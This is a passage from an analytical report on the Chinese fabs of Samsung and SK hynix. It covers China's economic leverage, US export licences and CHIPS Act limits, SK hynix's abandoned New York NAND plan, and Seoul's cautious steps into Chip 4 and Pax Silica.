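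National trade figures show a similar shift. Mainland China and Hong Kong took about 60% of South Korea's chip exports in 2021 and about 52% in 2024. Hong Kong is included because traders there send most of the chips on to the mainland. Taiwan's share more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, to over 14%, because most HBM goes there for packaging. An HBM stack for Nvidia therefore counts as an export to Taiwan, even though the memory maker may record it as a US sale.

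These figures overstate how much memory Chinese consumers use. Some of the chips go to the Korean companies' own packaging plants, and Chinese factories build others into phones and servers for foreign brands. China's share of the trade has probably fallen further since 2024 as HBM sales have grown, although record prices for ordinary DRAM have made sales to China more valuable.

Korean companies are losing share in China's NAND market. 권 cites estimates by Omdia, a market research firm, that Samsung's share fell from 36% in 2025 to 33.5% in the second quarter of 2026, and SK hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC rose from 28% to 38.5% over the same period and overtook Samsung.

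### Factories, customers and raw materials

The Korean press estimates that Samsung has invested a total of about 33 trillion won in China and SK hynix about 35 trillion won, or roughly $25 billion each. The companies cannot recover most of this money by leaving. But these totals overstate what they would lose if the fabs closed, because chipmakers usually write off their machines over about five years, and much of the equipment is older than that.

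At present prices, the fabs' output matters more than their past cost. SK hynix's revenue from ordinary DRAM was about $48 billion in the third quarter of 2026, based on TrendForce's total for DRAM minus Bernstein's estimate for HBM. If Wuxi accounted for 30–40% of that, its output was worth $14–19 billion. Two such quarters would bring in more than SK hynix has invested in China in twenty years. This estimate may be too high, because Wuxi's products are probably cheaper than the company's average, but losing even half that amount would be serious.

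Beijing can restrict Korean firms' memory sales without acting against their fabs in China. For instance, it could tell state-owned companies and data-centre operators to buy Chinese memory, and Korean firms would then lose sales of chips made in Korea as well as in China. The loss would be worst in a glut, when other buyers would take the chips only at lower prices.

Samsung and SK hynix would still depend on Chinese minerals if they closed every plant in China and lost every Chinese customer, because their fabs in South Korea need those minerals too. A coalition could reduce South Korea's exposure by helping the companies move production out of China, but only new mines, refineries and stockpiles would protect their supply of materials.

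### What a halt at Wuxi would remove from the market

SK hynix earned 28.7% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue is a fair guide to volume and Wuxi makes 40% of the company's DRAM, a complete halt there would remove more than a tenth of world supply:

28.7% × 40% ≈ 11.5%

If Wuxi makes 30% of SK hynix's output, the loss would be 8.6%. SK hynix makes its HBM in Korea, so the direct loss would be entirely in ordinary DRAM, which brings in about nine-tenths of the industry's revenue. Buyers of ordinary DRAM would lose 10–13% of their supply.

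A fire at SK hynix's Wuxi plant in September 2013 showed in part how the market would react to losing the plant's output. Wuxi then made about half of the company's DRAM, or roughly a seventh of the world's. The fire stopped production, and spot prices for a common DRAM chip rose by about a fifth, even though part of the plant restarted within days. Full recovery took months. A similar stoppage might raise prices more in the present shortage.

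Losing Wuxi's output would hurt allied buyers even if the fab had sold every chip to Chinese customers, because those customers would then bid against American and Japanese buyers for the remaining supply. SK hynix might also move wafers in Korea from HBM to ordinary DRAM to meet its contracts. That could replace many of the lost chips, but less HBM would mean fewer accelerators.

The same method gives a larger figure for NAND. The two Korean companies account for about 51% of world sales. If Samsung's share is 30% and SK hynix's is 21%, a halt at both Xi'an and Dalian would remove 16–20% of world supply. A NAND shortage would delay some AI projects but would not stop accelerator production.

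### The retaliation over THAAD

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight. Seoul and Washington said it was for defence against North Korea. China objected that the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory and began to pressure Korean businesses.

Lotte, a Korean retail group, suffered most because it had given up a golf course for the THAAD missile defence site. Chinese inspectors closed most of its 112 stores in China, usually citing fire safety, and Lotte later left the Chinese supermarket business. In March 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. About 4.2 million Chinese visitors came that year, down from 8.1 million in 2016. Hyundai and Kia's sales in China fell by more than a third, although they were also losing customers to Chinese carmakers for other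 reasons.

The Hyundai Research Institute, a private think tank, estimated that the dispute would cost South Korea 8.5 trillion won in 2017, about 0.5% of its GDP, and China 1.1 trillion won. The Bank of Korea estimated that it cut South Korea's growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. Both estimates depend on what tourists and shoppers would otherwise have spent, but they are similar in scale and suggest that the damage to the economy was modest, though it was painful for some companies.

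China's retaliation over THAAD did not extend to memory chips, for which Chinese phone and computer makers had no domestic supplier. South Korea's total exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, largely because a memory boom had made chips more expensive. But from 2016 the Chinese government kept electric cars with Korean batteries off its subsidy lists, which benefited Chinese battery makers. These restrictions began before the THAAD decision, so political retaliation is only part of the explanation. Still, they suggest that a Korean industry is in more danger once China has companies that could replace it.

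Seoul kept its THAAD missile battery, but in October 2017 its foreign minister told the National Assembly that the government was not considering more batteries, would not join an American missile-defence network and would not turn cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day South Korea and China announced that they would repair relations. Beijing had obtained statements about Seoul's future cooperation with its allies, the kind of concession that would worry a coalition.

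### China's restriction on Micron

In 2023 Beijing acted against an American memory maker, Micron, rather than a Korean one. China's internet regulator opened a security review of Micron's products in March. In May it announced, without publishing its evidence, that the products had failed and that operators of critical information infrastructure must stop buying them. Customers with headquarters in mainland China and Hong Kong had provided about a quarter of Micron's revenue, and the company estimated that it could lose about half of those sales.

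Samsung and SK hynix were the obvious replacements for Micron. In April, before the regulator had decided, the *Financial Times* reported that the White House had asked Seoul to urge the two companies not to fill the gap if China banned Micron. The Korean government made no public promise, and a senior trade official said companies would decide for themselves what to sell. It would also have been hard to prove that a particular sale had replaced Micron's, because the market was oversupplied and both Korean companies were looking for customers.

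Micron's server business in China never recovered, and by October 2025 the company was preparing to leave it, according to Reuters. Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese memory makers picked up the orders. The case suggests that coalition members would profit from Chinese pressure on one another unless they had agreed in advance not to. Such an agreement would have to set out how to check compliance and who would pay for the lost sales.

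China could punish Micron with little harm to Chinese buyers because they could still get memory from Korean suppliers. If it restricted Samsung and SK hynix at the same time, many buyers would have only Chinese memory left, since Micron is already shut out of sensitive uses. China could more easily punish one Korean company and let buyers move their orders to the other, as Nvidia does when it moves HBM orders between suppliers.

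### Chinese controls on minerals

South Korea bought about three-quarters of its imported silicon and germanium from China in 2022. Its memory fabs also rely on rare earths such as yttrium, whose compounds protect the inside of etching machines, and on tungsten, which forms the wiring between layers of NAND. The quantities are often small enough to stockpile, but a missing part or gas can stop a production line.

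In December 2024, one day after Washington extended its controls to HBM, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In the same announcement, it warned companies in other countries against passing Chinese supplies on to American buyers, so a Korean manufacturer that did so could break Chinese law. 商务部 (2025), a notice from China's commerce ministry, suspended the ban from 9 November 2025 until 27 November 2026.

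The rare-earth notice of 9 October 2025 applied more directly to the Korean companies. It singled out exports for developing or making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less and NAND with 256 layers or more, according to *Beijing tightens rare earth exports tied to semiconductors*. These categories include the newest memory that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea. Their fabs in China would not need an export licence for the same materials, so the notice gave the companies a reason to keep making chips there. Beijing suspended the notice for a year in November 2025 as part of a truce with Washington.

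Chinese officials can also target individual companies. In October 2025 China forbade its citizens and companies to deal with five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder that was helping to revive American shipbuilding. China suspended that order too. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, records a February 2026 ban on exporting dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 20 Japanese entities. A similar order against a Korean memory maker would hurt the company but leave most of South Korea's trade with China untouched.

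These measures also hurt China because they push customers towards other suppliers, as Japan's curbs did in 2019. Rare earths would be harder to replace than Japan's chip materials because China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, but a long embargo would make new refineries elsewhere profitable. Issuing licences slowly would put pressure on Korean companies with less risk of driving them to other suppliers.

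### YMTC's bonding patents and the draft technology rule

Korean companies now also appear to need Chinese technology. Conventional NAND has its memory cells and control circuits on the same wafer. As the number of layers approaches 400, stress from the stack can damage the circuits underneath. YMTC makes the cells and circuits on separate wafers and joins them, a design it calls Xtacking. 凤凰网's *400层闪存遇瓶颈，日媒称三星与SK海力士向长江存储寻求混合键合专利授权* (2026) cites teardowns in which memory cells took up more than 90% of the area of YMTC's chips, compared with 65–75% in conventional designs. With equally dense cells, a YMTC chip would store at least 20% more than a conventional chip of the same size.

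On 25 November 2026 *Nikkei Asia* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Samsung and SK hynix had agreed to use parts of this technology under cross-licences, which let companies use each other's patents. 凤凰网's *三星电子和SK海力士采用长江存储芯片堆叠技术* (2026) reports that YMTC did not reply to the newspaper and SK hynix declined to comment. Samsung would not discuss a licence but praised the advantages of bonding. In 2025 a Korean newspaper had reported a Samsung licence, which Samsung also never confirmed. The deals are plausible, but their terms are unknown.

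YMTC published 119 patents related to hybrid bonding between 2017 and January 2024. Samsung had 83 and SK hynix 11 by 2023. Patent counts do not measure importance, but YMTC has been willing to enforce its patents and has sued Micron for infringement in several jurisdictions since 2023. TechPowerUp's *Samsung and SK hynix to License YMTC's Xtacking Technology* argues that licensing YMTC's patents is much easier than designing around them. Samsung has little room to delay, because it began mass production of its first bonded NAND in August 2026.

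A draft Chinese rule could give Beijing a veto over such licences. On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those whose transfer abroad is banned or requires permission (商务部, 2026). The rule groups memory design with AI chip design and covers both DRAM and NAND, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). Finished chips and drives are not on the list. A ministry spokesperson said the rule was not aimed at any particular country or company.

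HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) lists three technical criteria, any of which would make a memory design subject to a licence:

- It uses wafer bonding.
- It transfers data at 1.5 gigabits per second or more.
- It stores at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre.

Xtacking meets the bonding criterion by definition. Almost all current DRAM transfers more than 1.5 gigabits per second on each connection, so the rule might also apply when a Korean company sends memory designs developed in China back to its headquarters. Provincial authorities would have 30 working days to assess an application and, once the parties had signed a contract, another 15 to issue the licence, so even a routine approval could take nine weeks.

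Public comments closed on 15 November, but part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before licensing listed technology for use abroad, and this also applies to transfers that were already under way on that date. They must state the recipient, the purpose and the expected price. If YMTC's licences are still being carried out, the ministry can probably learn their terms before deciding how to treat them.

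If Beijing blocked the licences, Samsung could still bond wafers but would be open to lawsuits, including in China, where a court could order it to stop making or selling the product. In 2018, a court in Fuzhou temporarily barred the memory maker Micron from selling some products in China. But blocking the licences would also hurt YMTC, because the deals would give it rights to Korean patents, which could protect it as it sells more abroad, and perhaps royalties.

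The licences would make a coalition member's newest storage chips partly dependent on YMTC, which is on the US Entity List of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. Today's HBM does not have that dependence, but later generations might, because SK hynix expects to adopt hybrid bonding for HBM5. However, stacking individual DRAM dies differs from joining two whole NAND wafers, and it is unclear how many of YMTC's patents would apply.

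### Whether the fabs are hostages

Some critics call the Korean fabs in China hostages, arguing that Seoul will hesitate to join any coalition Beijing opposes because Beijing could close the fabs. Chinese officials could apply pressure without seizing them, by delaying a customs clearance, ordering a safety inspection or preventing an engineer from leaving the country. They could also revive an investigation from 2018, when Chinese competition officials visited the offices of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron after a steep rise in DRAM prices. That inquiry ended without any announced penalty, and DRAM prices are far higher now.

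Defenders of the plants reply that China needs them. They employ thousands of people and pay local taxes, and Chinese factories use much of their output. When the authorities locked down Xi'an's 13 million residents over Covid in December 2021, Samsung reduced production but kept its fab there running. Closing a major Korean fab would also frighten other foreign investors when Beijing wants their money.

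China's need for the fabs makes closure unlikely but gives little protection against smaller measures. A two-week delay to a shipment of parts would do China almost no harm, but it could cost SK hynix hundreds of millions of dollars if it idled part of the Wuxi fab. Samsung and SK hynix still supply half of China's NAND market, but YMTC is growing fast enough that Beijing might soon tolerate disruption at the NAND fabs in Xi'an or Dalian. Wuxi, which makes DRAM, should remain valuable to China for longer because CXMT has only about 9% of the world DRAM market.

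Neither company can easily remove the danger by selling its fabs in China. The natural buyer for either site would be Chinese, but it would struggle to get American parts and service, and Washington would object to the sale of a working memory fab to a competitor of its allies. The companies can instead let the fabs age while they build in Korea. That would gradually reduce what Beijing could damage, but the companies would lose revenue and leave more of the Chinese market to YMTC and CXMT.

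## US permission for the Korean fabs in China

Samsung and SK hynix cannot run their Chinese fabs for long without American machines, spare parts and engineers, and since October 2022 they have needed US government permission to get them. Both companies had standing authorisations until the end of 2025 but now receive one-year licences. US policy is to keep the fabs at their present size and level of technology. In 2026 SK hynix offered to build fabs in New York if it could expand in Dalian, but it did not receive the licences and dropped the plan.

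### The October 2022 controls and the one-year exemption

The US rule of October 2022 depends on what a fab makes. A supplier needs a licence to send almost any American item for chip production, including spare parts, to a fab in China that makes one of the following:

- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less
- NAND with 128 layers or more
- logic chips in a 16-nanometre, 14-nanometre or finer process.

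All three Korean fabs exceeded the memory limits. The rule also bars Americans from working on such fabs without a licence, which affects the toolmakers' maintenance engineers. Commerce said it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Even a favourable review could take months, and parts in etching machines wear out much sooner.

Within days, Commerce exempted Samsung and SK hynix for one year, so their suppliers could keep shipping equipment and parts without individual licences. The exemption did not expressly forbid upgrades, but a new production line takes longer than a year to plan, install and pay for, so neither company could safely commit to building one. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, who then ran export controls at Commerce, said Washington would probably cap how advanced their Chinese production could become.

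### Validated end-user status and its revocation

In October 2023 Commerce replaced the exemption with validated end-user (VEU) status, which is more durable. VEU status lets a named factory receive listed items under a general authorisation, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. The programme dates from 2007, and a committee from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides who qualifies. Samsung's Xi'an fab and SK hynix's Wuxi fab already had VEU status, but for a narrower range of items. Commerce extended their authorisations to nearly everything they needed except EUV machines. The Dalian fab was listed under the name of its former owner, Intel.

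Validated end-user (VEU) status had no expiry date and permitted upgrades. While it lasted, Samsung moved much of its Xi'an production from 128-layer NAND to chips with about 200 layers.

The Trump administration called this arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and ended it with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). The rule was published on 2 September 2025 and removed all three Korean fabs from the list on 31 December. Commerce said it would license what the fabs needed for their existing operations, but not expansion or upgrades. The bureau expected 1,000 more licence applications a year. It estimated that these would add only 495 hours of paperwork, about half an hour each, but this excludes the time fabs spend waiting for an answer.

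Commerce avoided most of those applications by offering a single licence for each site. The companies list the types and quantities of equipment they will need during the year, and US officials review the list, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). Reuters reported on 30 December 2025, one day before VEU status ended, that both companies had their licences for 2026.

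| Period | Form of permission | What suppliers could ship | Upgrades and expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | One-year exemption | Equipment and parts for the existing fabs | Not expressly forbidden, but hard to plan |
| October 2023 to December 2025 | VEU status, with no expiry date | Nearly everything except EUV machines | Upgrades allowed; the CHIPS Act limited expansion |
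| 2026 | Annual licence | Approved types and quantities | Policy is to refuse both |

The annual list is hard to get right because a chipmaker can predict routine maintenance fairly well, but not which machines will break. If it asks for too little, it may have to apply again while part of a line stands idle. If it asks for much more than it used the year before, US officials may suspect that it is planning to expand. Officials can also learn a good deal from the list about each fab's condition and the company's plans for it.

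### What a memory fab loses when it cannot upgrade

Memory makers sell bits, and the price of a bit usually falls from year to year. A fab stays profitable by getting more bits from each wafer. In NAND, that mostly means adding layers. If each layer holds the same amount of data, moving from 192 layers to 240 gives 25% more bits per wafer. The additional layers take longer to deposit and etch, so the wafer also costs more to process. If it costs 10% more, each bit becomes 12% cheaper:

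1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88

The table compares two fabs that start with the same costs. The assumptions are that prices fall by 15% a year and that upgrades reduce one fab's cost per bit at the same rate.

| Year | Price per bit | Cost per bit without upgrades | Cost per bit with upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 85 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 72 | 70 | 51 |
| 3 | 61 | 70 | 43 |

The fab without upgrades barely breaks even in the second year and loses money in the third. Real fabs decline less steadily, because their costs fall once the owner has written off the machines, and an old fab can earn cash for years. A shortage also hides the problem, as it did for most of 2026, when even old types of memory sold at high prices.

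Dalian is already behind its main local competitor, YMTC, in layer count. It makes 192-layer NAND, while YMTC mostly makes 160- and 232-layer chips and has begun small-scale production at 294 layers, as 권 reports. Layer count is an imperfect measure because manufacturers also differ in how densely they pack each layer, but YMTC's bonded design gives it an advantage in density too.

DRAM makers get more bits per wafer mainly by shrinking the memory cells, and the newest processes need EUV machines. SK hynix hoped to install EUV machines at Wuxi, but American officials objected. TrendForce reports that SK hynix will keep using the older 1z and 1a processes at Wuxi and reserve 1b and 1c for Icheon and Cheongju in Korea. SK hynix makes its HBM4 from 1b dies, so Wuxi cannot supply the dies for it.

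### The CHIPS Act's limits on expansion

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts the same fabs through its subsidy contracts. A company that accepts a subsidy agrees not to materially expand chip production in China for ten years, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the whole award if it does. In December 2024 Samsung finalised an award of up to $4.75 billion for Texas, and SK hynix finalised one of up to $458 million for Indiana.

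The Commerce Department set the limits in 2023. For advanced chips, a company may not add cleanrooms, production lines or other space that would raise a fab's capacity by more than 5%. For older chips the limit is 10%, with some exceptions. Capacity is measured in wafers, so a company can convert a line to denser memory without using up its allowance, if it can get the tools. Xi'an processes an estimated 270,000 wafers a month, so Samsung could add 13,500 under the 5% limit. Dalian, at about 100,000, could add 5,000.

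The subsidy alone is a weak restraint on SK hynix. The maximum award is about 1% of what the company planned to spend in New York, and it could repay the money if expansion in China were valuable enough. It cannot avoid export licence requirements by paying. However, the federal tax credit for new American fabs carries a similar condition on China and was potentially worth far more than the subsidy.

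### The upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian in 2026

Despite the stated policy, both companies are upgrading their Chinese NAND fabs. They confirmed this to Reuters in October and said they were working closely with Washington.

Samsung is converting part of its Xi'an site to 286-layer NAND, a project it calls Monami internally. Sources told Reuters that the company aims to make 5,000 of these wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. Those volumes would be about 2% and 15% of the site's estimated capacity. SK hynix plans to move its Dalian site from 192 layers to 240 or more. 凤凰网 reports that it has permission to go up to 240 layers and may ask for permission to develop chips with over 300 there, to prepare for production in the United States.

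Samsung says its project complies with US rules and neither expands capacity nor adds a building. The claim about capacity is true if capacity is measured in wafers. But a 286-layer wafer holds 43% more bits than a 200-layer one if the layers are equally dense. Converting 40,000 of Xi'an's 270,000 monthly wafers would therefore raise the site's bit output by about 6%, as long as the total number of wafers stayed the same. That total might fall because 286-layer wafers take longer to process.

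Samsung's explanation addresses only expansion, but Commerce said it would also refuse tools for upgrades. The permission for 240 layers at Dalian suggests that officials apply the policy less strictly than they describe it, or that they honour approvals from before 2026. Some of the machines may also have arrived under VEU status. SK hynix's spending rose by 102% at Wuxi and 52% at Dalian in 2025, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times*. A rush to install equipment before the rules changed would explain part of that increase, but so would the recovery in memory prices. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for either project Washington has licensed.

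Replacing old machines can also make maintenance hard to distinguish from upgrading. When an etching machine wears out, its manufacturer may no longer sell the same model, and the current one may etch deeper holes through more layers. Officials can refuse the newer machine and let the production line decline, or allow it and rely on the company not to use its full capability. A limit on the number of layers is easier to check than a company's reasons for wanting a machine, because anyone can buy the finished chip and count its layers.

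### The 2027 licences and the MATCH Act

The current licences cover only 2026. In early November, SK hynix and Commerce were still negotiating a licence for the equipment Dalian will need in 2027 to maintain its current production, separately from the request to expand. No approval for either company appears to have become public by early December. This does not suggest a refusal, since the 2026 licences became known only two days before they were needed. But fab managers who must order parts with long delivery times need to know the rules well before 30 December.

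The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, could tighten the restrictions further. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt American controls on chipmaking tools, after which their companies could face penalties, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. A Korean fab in China that cannot get an American machine may now be able to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron, if the Japanese government allows the sale. The act would block many such sales and could also restrict servicing. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objects that allies should negotiate export controls instead of having them imposed.

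The act's effect on Samsung and SK hynix depends largely on whether it exempts foreign-owned fabs (고, 2026, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*). Without an exemption, it would make their Chinese fabs harder to upgrade, but it would also slow CXMT and YMTC, which rely on Japanese and Dutch machines too. The Korean companies could then do worse in their Chinese fabs but better in the world market. Supporters hoped to pass the act with the annual defence bill before the end of 2026, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that it may slip to 2027.

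The companies are also preparing to lose access to Western tools. Both have tested Chinese-made equipment, which costs 20–30% less, according to bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site. Testing the equipment does not mean they are ready to rely on it in volume production, where a small loss of yield can outweigh the lower price.

### Dalian and the New York fabs

SK hynix finished a second building at Dalian (Mod B) in 2023 but never fully equipped it because NAND prices were very low at the time, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). By 2026, demand from AI data centres had made the empty space valuable. Under VEU status, the company could have brought in American tools without individual licences, but it now needed the Commerce Department's approval.

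Washington wanted more memory production in the United States. SK hynix proposed that Solidigm, its American subsidiary, build two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, possibly rising to $100 billion over time. Additional production at Dalian, China, would help pay for them. Chen (2026) reported in late October, in *SK Hynix's Solidigm ties US$45B US NAND fab to Washington nod*, that the company had made the American fabs conditional on the US licences for production in China.

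The talks began well. In late August Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls. A person familiar with the meeting told Reuters that the officials seemed excited by the investment. By early November Solidigm had met Commerce officials nearly ten times and repeatedly redrafted its applications with their help.

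But at a meeting in the last week of October, Kessler repeated that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand capacity. Commerce never formally refused the licence, so Solidigm had no decision to challenge and still had some reason to wait.

SK hynix also needed a waiver from the Treasury to buy the tools, because American rules restrict some investments in Chinese technology. The Treasury said it would wait to see what Commerce did, according to AsiaOne. Leland Miller, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thought nothing would happen without White House approval.

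Meanwhile, the plan was becoming harder to finance. Solidigm had considered selling shares in the United States to help pay for new fabs. SK hynix halted that review in October, citing market conditions, after South Korean authorities raised concerns about the interests of its existing shareholders. In November, NAND prices fell across all product lines, ending a rally that had begun in late 2025. The Korea Times reports that TrendForce now expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, partly because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders.

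The tax credit covers 35% of qualifying investment in American chip fabs, but only if construction begins by the end of 2026. If the entire $45 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth almost $16 billion. The government can recover the money if the company materially expands advanced chip production in China within ten years. Solidigm would therefore probably have wanted both the licence to fill Mod B and an assurance that doing so did not count as expansion.

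On Thursday 3 December the company told New York officials that it was withdrawing. It gave up its option to lease the land, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). The news became public the next day, when the Dalian licences had still not been granted. Anthony Picente, the executive of Oneida County, where the site is, said Solidigm "just couldn't get everything they needed in place". He mentioned the missing licences and the expiring credit. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration. Solidigm says it is still looking for locations around the world.

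The missing licences were probably a necessary part of the explanation, because Solidigm had made them a condition before prices turned, but it is less certain that granting them would have saved the project. A fab begun in 2026 would have opened years after the glut expected in 2027, so the glut would not have ruined its first sales. But falling prices reduced Dalian's earnings in the meantime, and those earnings were supposed to help pay for New York. SK hynix might therefore have postponed construction even if Commerce had approved the tools in August. Without that approval, the company had nothing to wait for except a credit that was about to expire.

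### Whether annual licences bind Korea to Washington or weaken it

One argument for annual licences is that the Korean fabs could help China. Engineers at the fabs may move to Chinese companies, as some already have, and Beijing could seize the fabs in a crisis. Keeping them a generation or two behind limits what China would gain. Commerce also argues that VEU status gave a few foreign companies privileges their competitors lacked.

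Annual renewal also gives Washington influence over the companies. They disclose their equipment needs, discuss their plans with US officials and keep their best DRAM processes in Korea. SK hynix's offer to invest $45 billion in the United States is good evidence of how much it values the permission. But SK hynix also keeps advanced production in Korea to protect its technology and because its research teams there work best beside the newest lines.

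There is less evidence that the licences influence the South Korean government. Seoul signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025, and the companies' first annual licences became public 18 days later. No public evidence connects the two events, and Seoul had stronger reasons to stay close to Washington, including tariffs and defence. The United States would also find it hard to carry out its strongest threat, stopping production at the Wuxi fab, because that would remove about a tenth of the world's DRAM and raise prices for American data centres. US officials can therefore more credibly threaten to refuse an upgrade than to withhold the parts that keep a fab running.

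Critics reply that the policy punishes an ally's companies for factories they built or bought when Washington had no objection. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma repeat the *Global Times*'s complaint about lost income for American fabs, and add that long delays can end a project even without a refusal. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but the New York case fits it fairly well. Lutnick and Kessler worked in the same department, but Lutnick wanted the investment and Kessler wanted no growth in China, so SK hynix could not satisfy both. Companies have less reason to offer concessions if Washington gives nothing in return.

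The Korean companies have also lost market share to YMTC, which is consistent with the criticism. Regulation limited their upgrades while YMTC was improving its chips, although Chinese customers' preference for domestic suppliers probably helped YMTC too. This hurts an AI coalition less than it hurts the companies, because NAND supply does not limit accelerator production as HBM supply does. Both companies currently earn enough from DRAM to survive a weaker NAND business in China.

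Complying with US rules may also become riskier for Korean companies in China. A Chinese decree introduced in 2026 lets the authorities punish companies, for example by freezing their assets or restricting their trade, if they help enforce foreign measures that Beijing considers harmful (정, 2026, *美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권*). China has used the decree to forbid cooperation with two European Union subsidy investigations. If China applied it to export controls, a Korean company could be penalised there for accepting the conditions of its American licence.

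The policy's effect on Chinese toolmakers may matter more in the long run. Samsung and SK hynix know how to find faults in a new machine and tell the manufacturer how to fix them. If US refusals push them to install Chinese equipment in Xi'an or Dalian, those toolmakers will gain experience they can use to supply YMTC and CXMT, and the Korean fabs will depend less on American permission. Allowing the fabs modest upgrades with American tools would reduce that risk and keep some Chinese buyers from switching to YMTC, but it would also mean more advanced production in China.

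## From Chip 4 to Pax Silica: how far Seoul has committed itself

South Korea has joined two US-led groups on chip supply, and neither requires it to make significant sacrifices. In 2022 the government took about five months to agree to a first meeting of Chip 4, a proposed forum with the United States, Japan and Taiwan. In December 2025 it signed the Pax Silica declaration on launch day. Pax Silica was easier to join because its text was mild, Taiwan did not sign it, and refusing Washington had become riskier. Seoul has also moved closer to Beijing since then, so its quick signature is weak evidence that it has chosen a side.

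### Meetings, declarations and commitments

A government commits itself when it accepts an obligation to do something it would otherwise avoid, such as refusing a profitable sale, showing company data to other coalition members or reserving scarce memory chips for them. Attending a meeting does not create such an obligation, and a declaration does so only if it requires signatories to take steps of this kind.

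An act that doesn't bind a government to anything can still harm it if another state punishes it. Beijing could have retaliated against South Korea merely for sending officials to a Chip 4 meeting. Attending would then have shown some resolve, but Seoul could still have left the group the next day.

South Korea also bears costs that do not commit it to a coalition. Samsung and SK hynix keep HBM from Chinese companies because American law requires it. Seoul made its $350 billion investment pledge to get lower tariffs.

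### The American proposal and Seoul's answer

The United States proposed Chip 4 in about March 2022, under the name East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Network, to combine American chip design with Korean and Taiwanese manufacturing. Bae and Jo's *US Asks South Korea for Response on Joining 'Chip 4 Alliance'* reports that by mid-July Japan and Taiwan had reacted favourably but Seoul had not replied. Washington wanted an answer by the end of August, when it hoped to hold the first working-level meeting. A senior official in the Korean president's office said the government had no agreed position yet.

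The debate in Seoul was mostly about China, which bought more Korean chips than any other country. K-ERC's *Seoul weighs 'Chip 4' alliance as ties with China hang in balance*, reposted from the Korea Herald, quotes the securities analyst Jay Kim, who thought Beijing was unlikely to punish Korean chipmakers because China needed their products. He was more worried about other Korean industries and about the advanced materials that chipmakers use. When China retaliated earlier over the THAAD missile-defence system, it hurt Korean retailers and tourism but spared memory chips.

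South Korea's decision on Chip 4 came at a bad time. In early August, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters. President Yoon Suk-yeol did not meet her when she went on to Seoul. On 7 August, an unnamed official in his office said South Korea had told Washington it intended to take part in Chip 4. Industry Minister Lee Chang-yang confirmed the next day that it would attend a preliminary meeting.

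The minister rejected "an isolated group that excludes a specific country" and said South Korea would explain at the meeting how it thought Chip 4 should work, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea joining 'Chip 4' meeting despite Beijing's opposition*. The government avoided the word "alliance" and called the group a consultative body. The minister did not publicly threaten to stay away if the other governments disagreed, so these were preferences rather than firm conditions.

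### Park Jin's talks in Qingdao

Foreign Minister Park Jin met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Qingdao on 9 August, one day after the announcement. Asia Economy reported that Wang raised Chip 4 first. He complained that "certain countries" were politicising trade and urged South Korea to help China resist them, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and ROK Agree to Jointly Keep Industrial and Supply Chains Stable* (2022). A Korean official said Wang also expected Seoul to keep making "sound judgements" about its own interests. The warning was polite, but Korean officials remembered China's retaliation over THAAD.

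Park replied that South Korea did not mean to exclude anyone and that its trade with China would make doing so difficult. He suggested that South Korea could be a bridge between China and the other members, and said its one-China policy had not changed. The Korea Daily's *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao* (2022) reports that he was much firmer about defence. The previous government had told Beijing in 2017 that it would limit military cooperation with the United States and Japan, and Park said this was "not an agreement or a promise".

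Yoon's government was therefore willing to annoy Beijing over missile defence but tried hard to reassure it about chips. That suggests it was worried about Korean companies' business in China rather than generally deferential to Beijing. Park's comment also shows how little a policy statement can bind a later government. Washington would have the same problem if a future Korean president lost interest in a declaration a predecessor had signed.

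### What Chip 4 did in 2022 and 2023

The United States first convened the Chip 4 working group in September 2022. Jo (2022), in *Preliminary 'Chip 4' meeting expected next week as China monitors*, had expected the meeting in the last week of that month. Senior officials held their first video meeting on 16 February 2023 and talked mainly about keeping chip supplies steady, according to the South China Morning Post.

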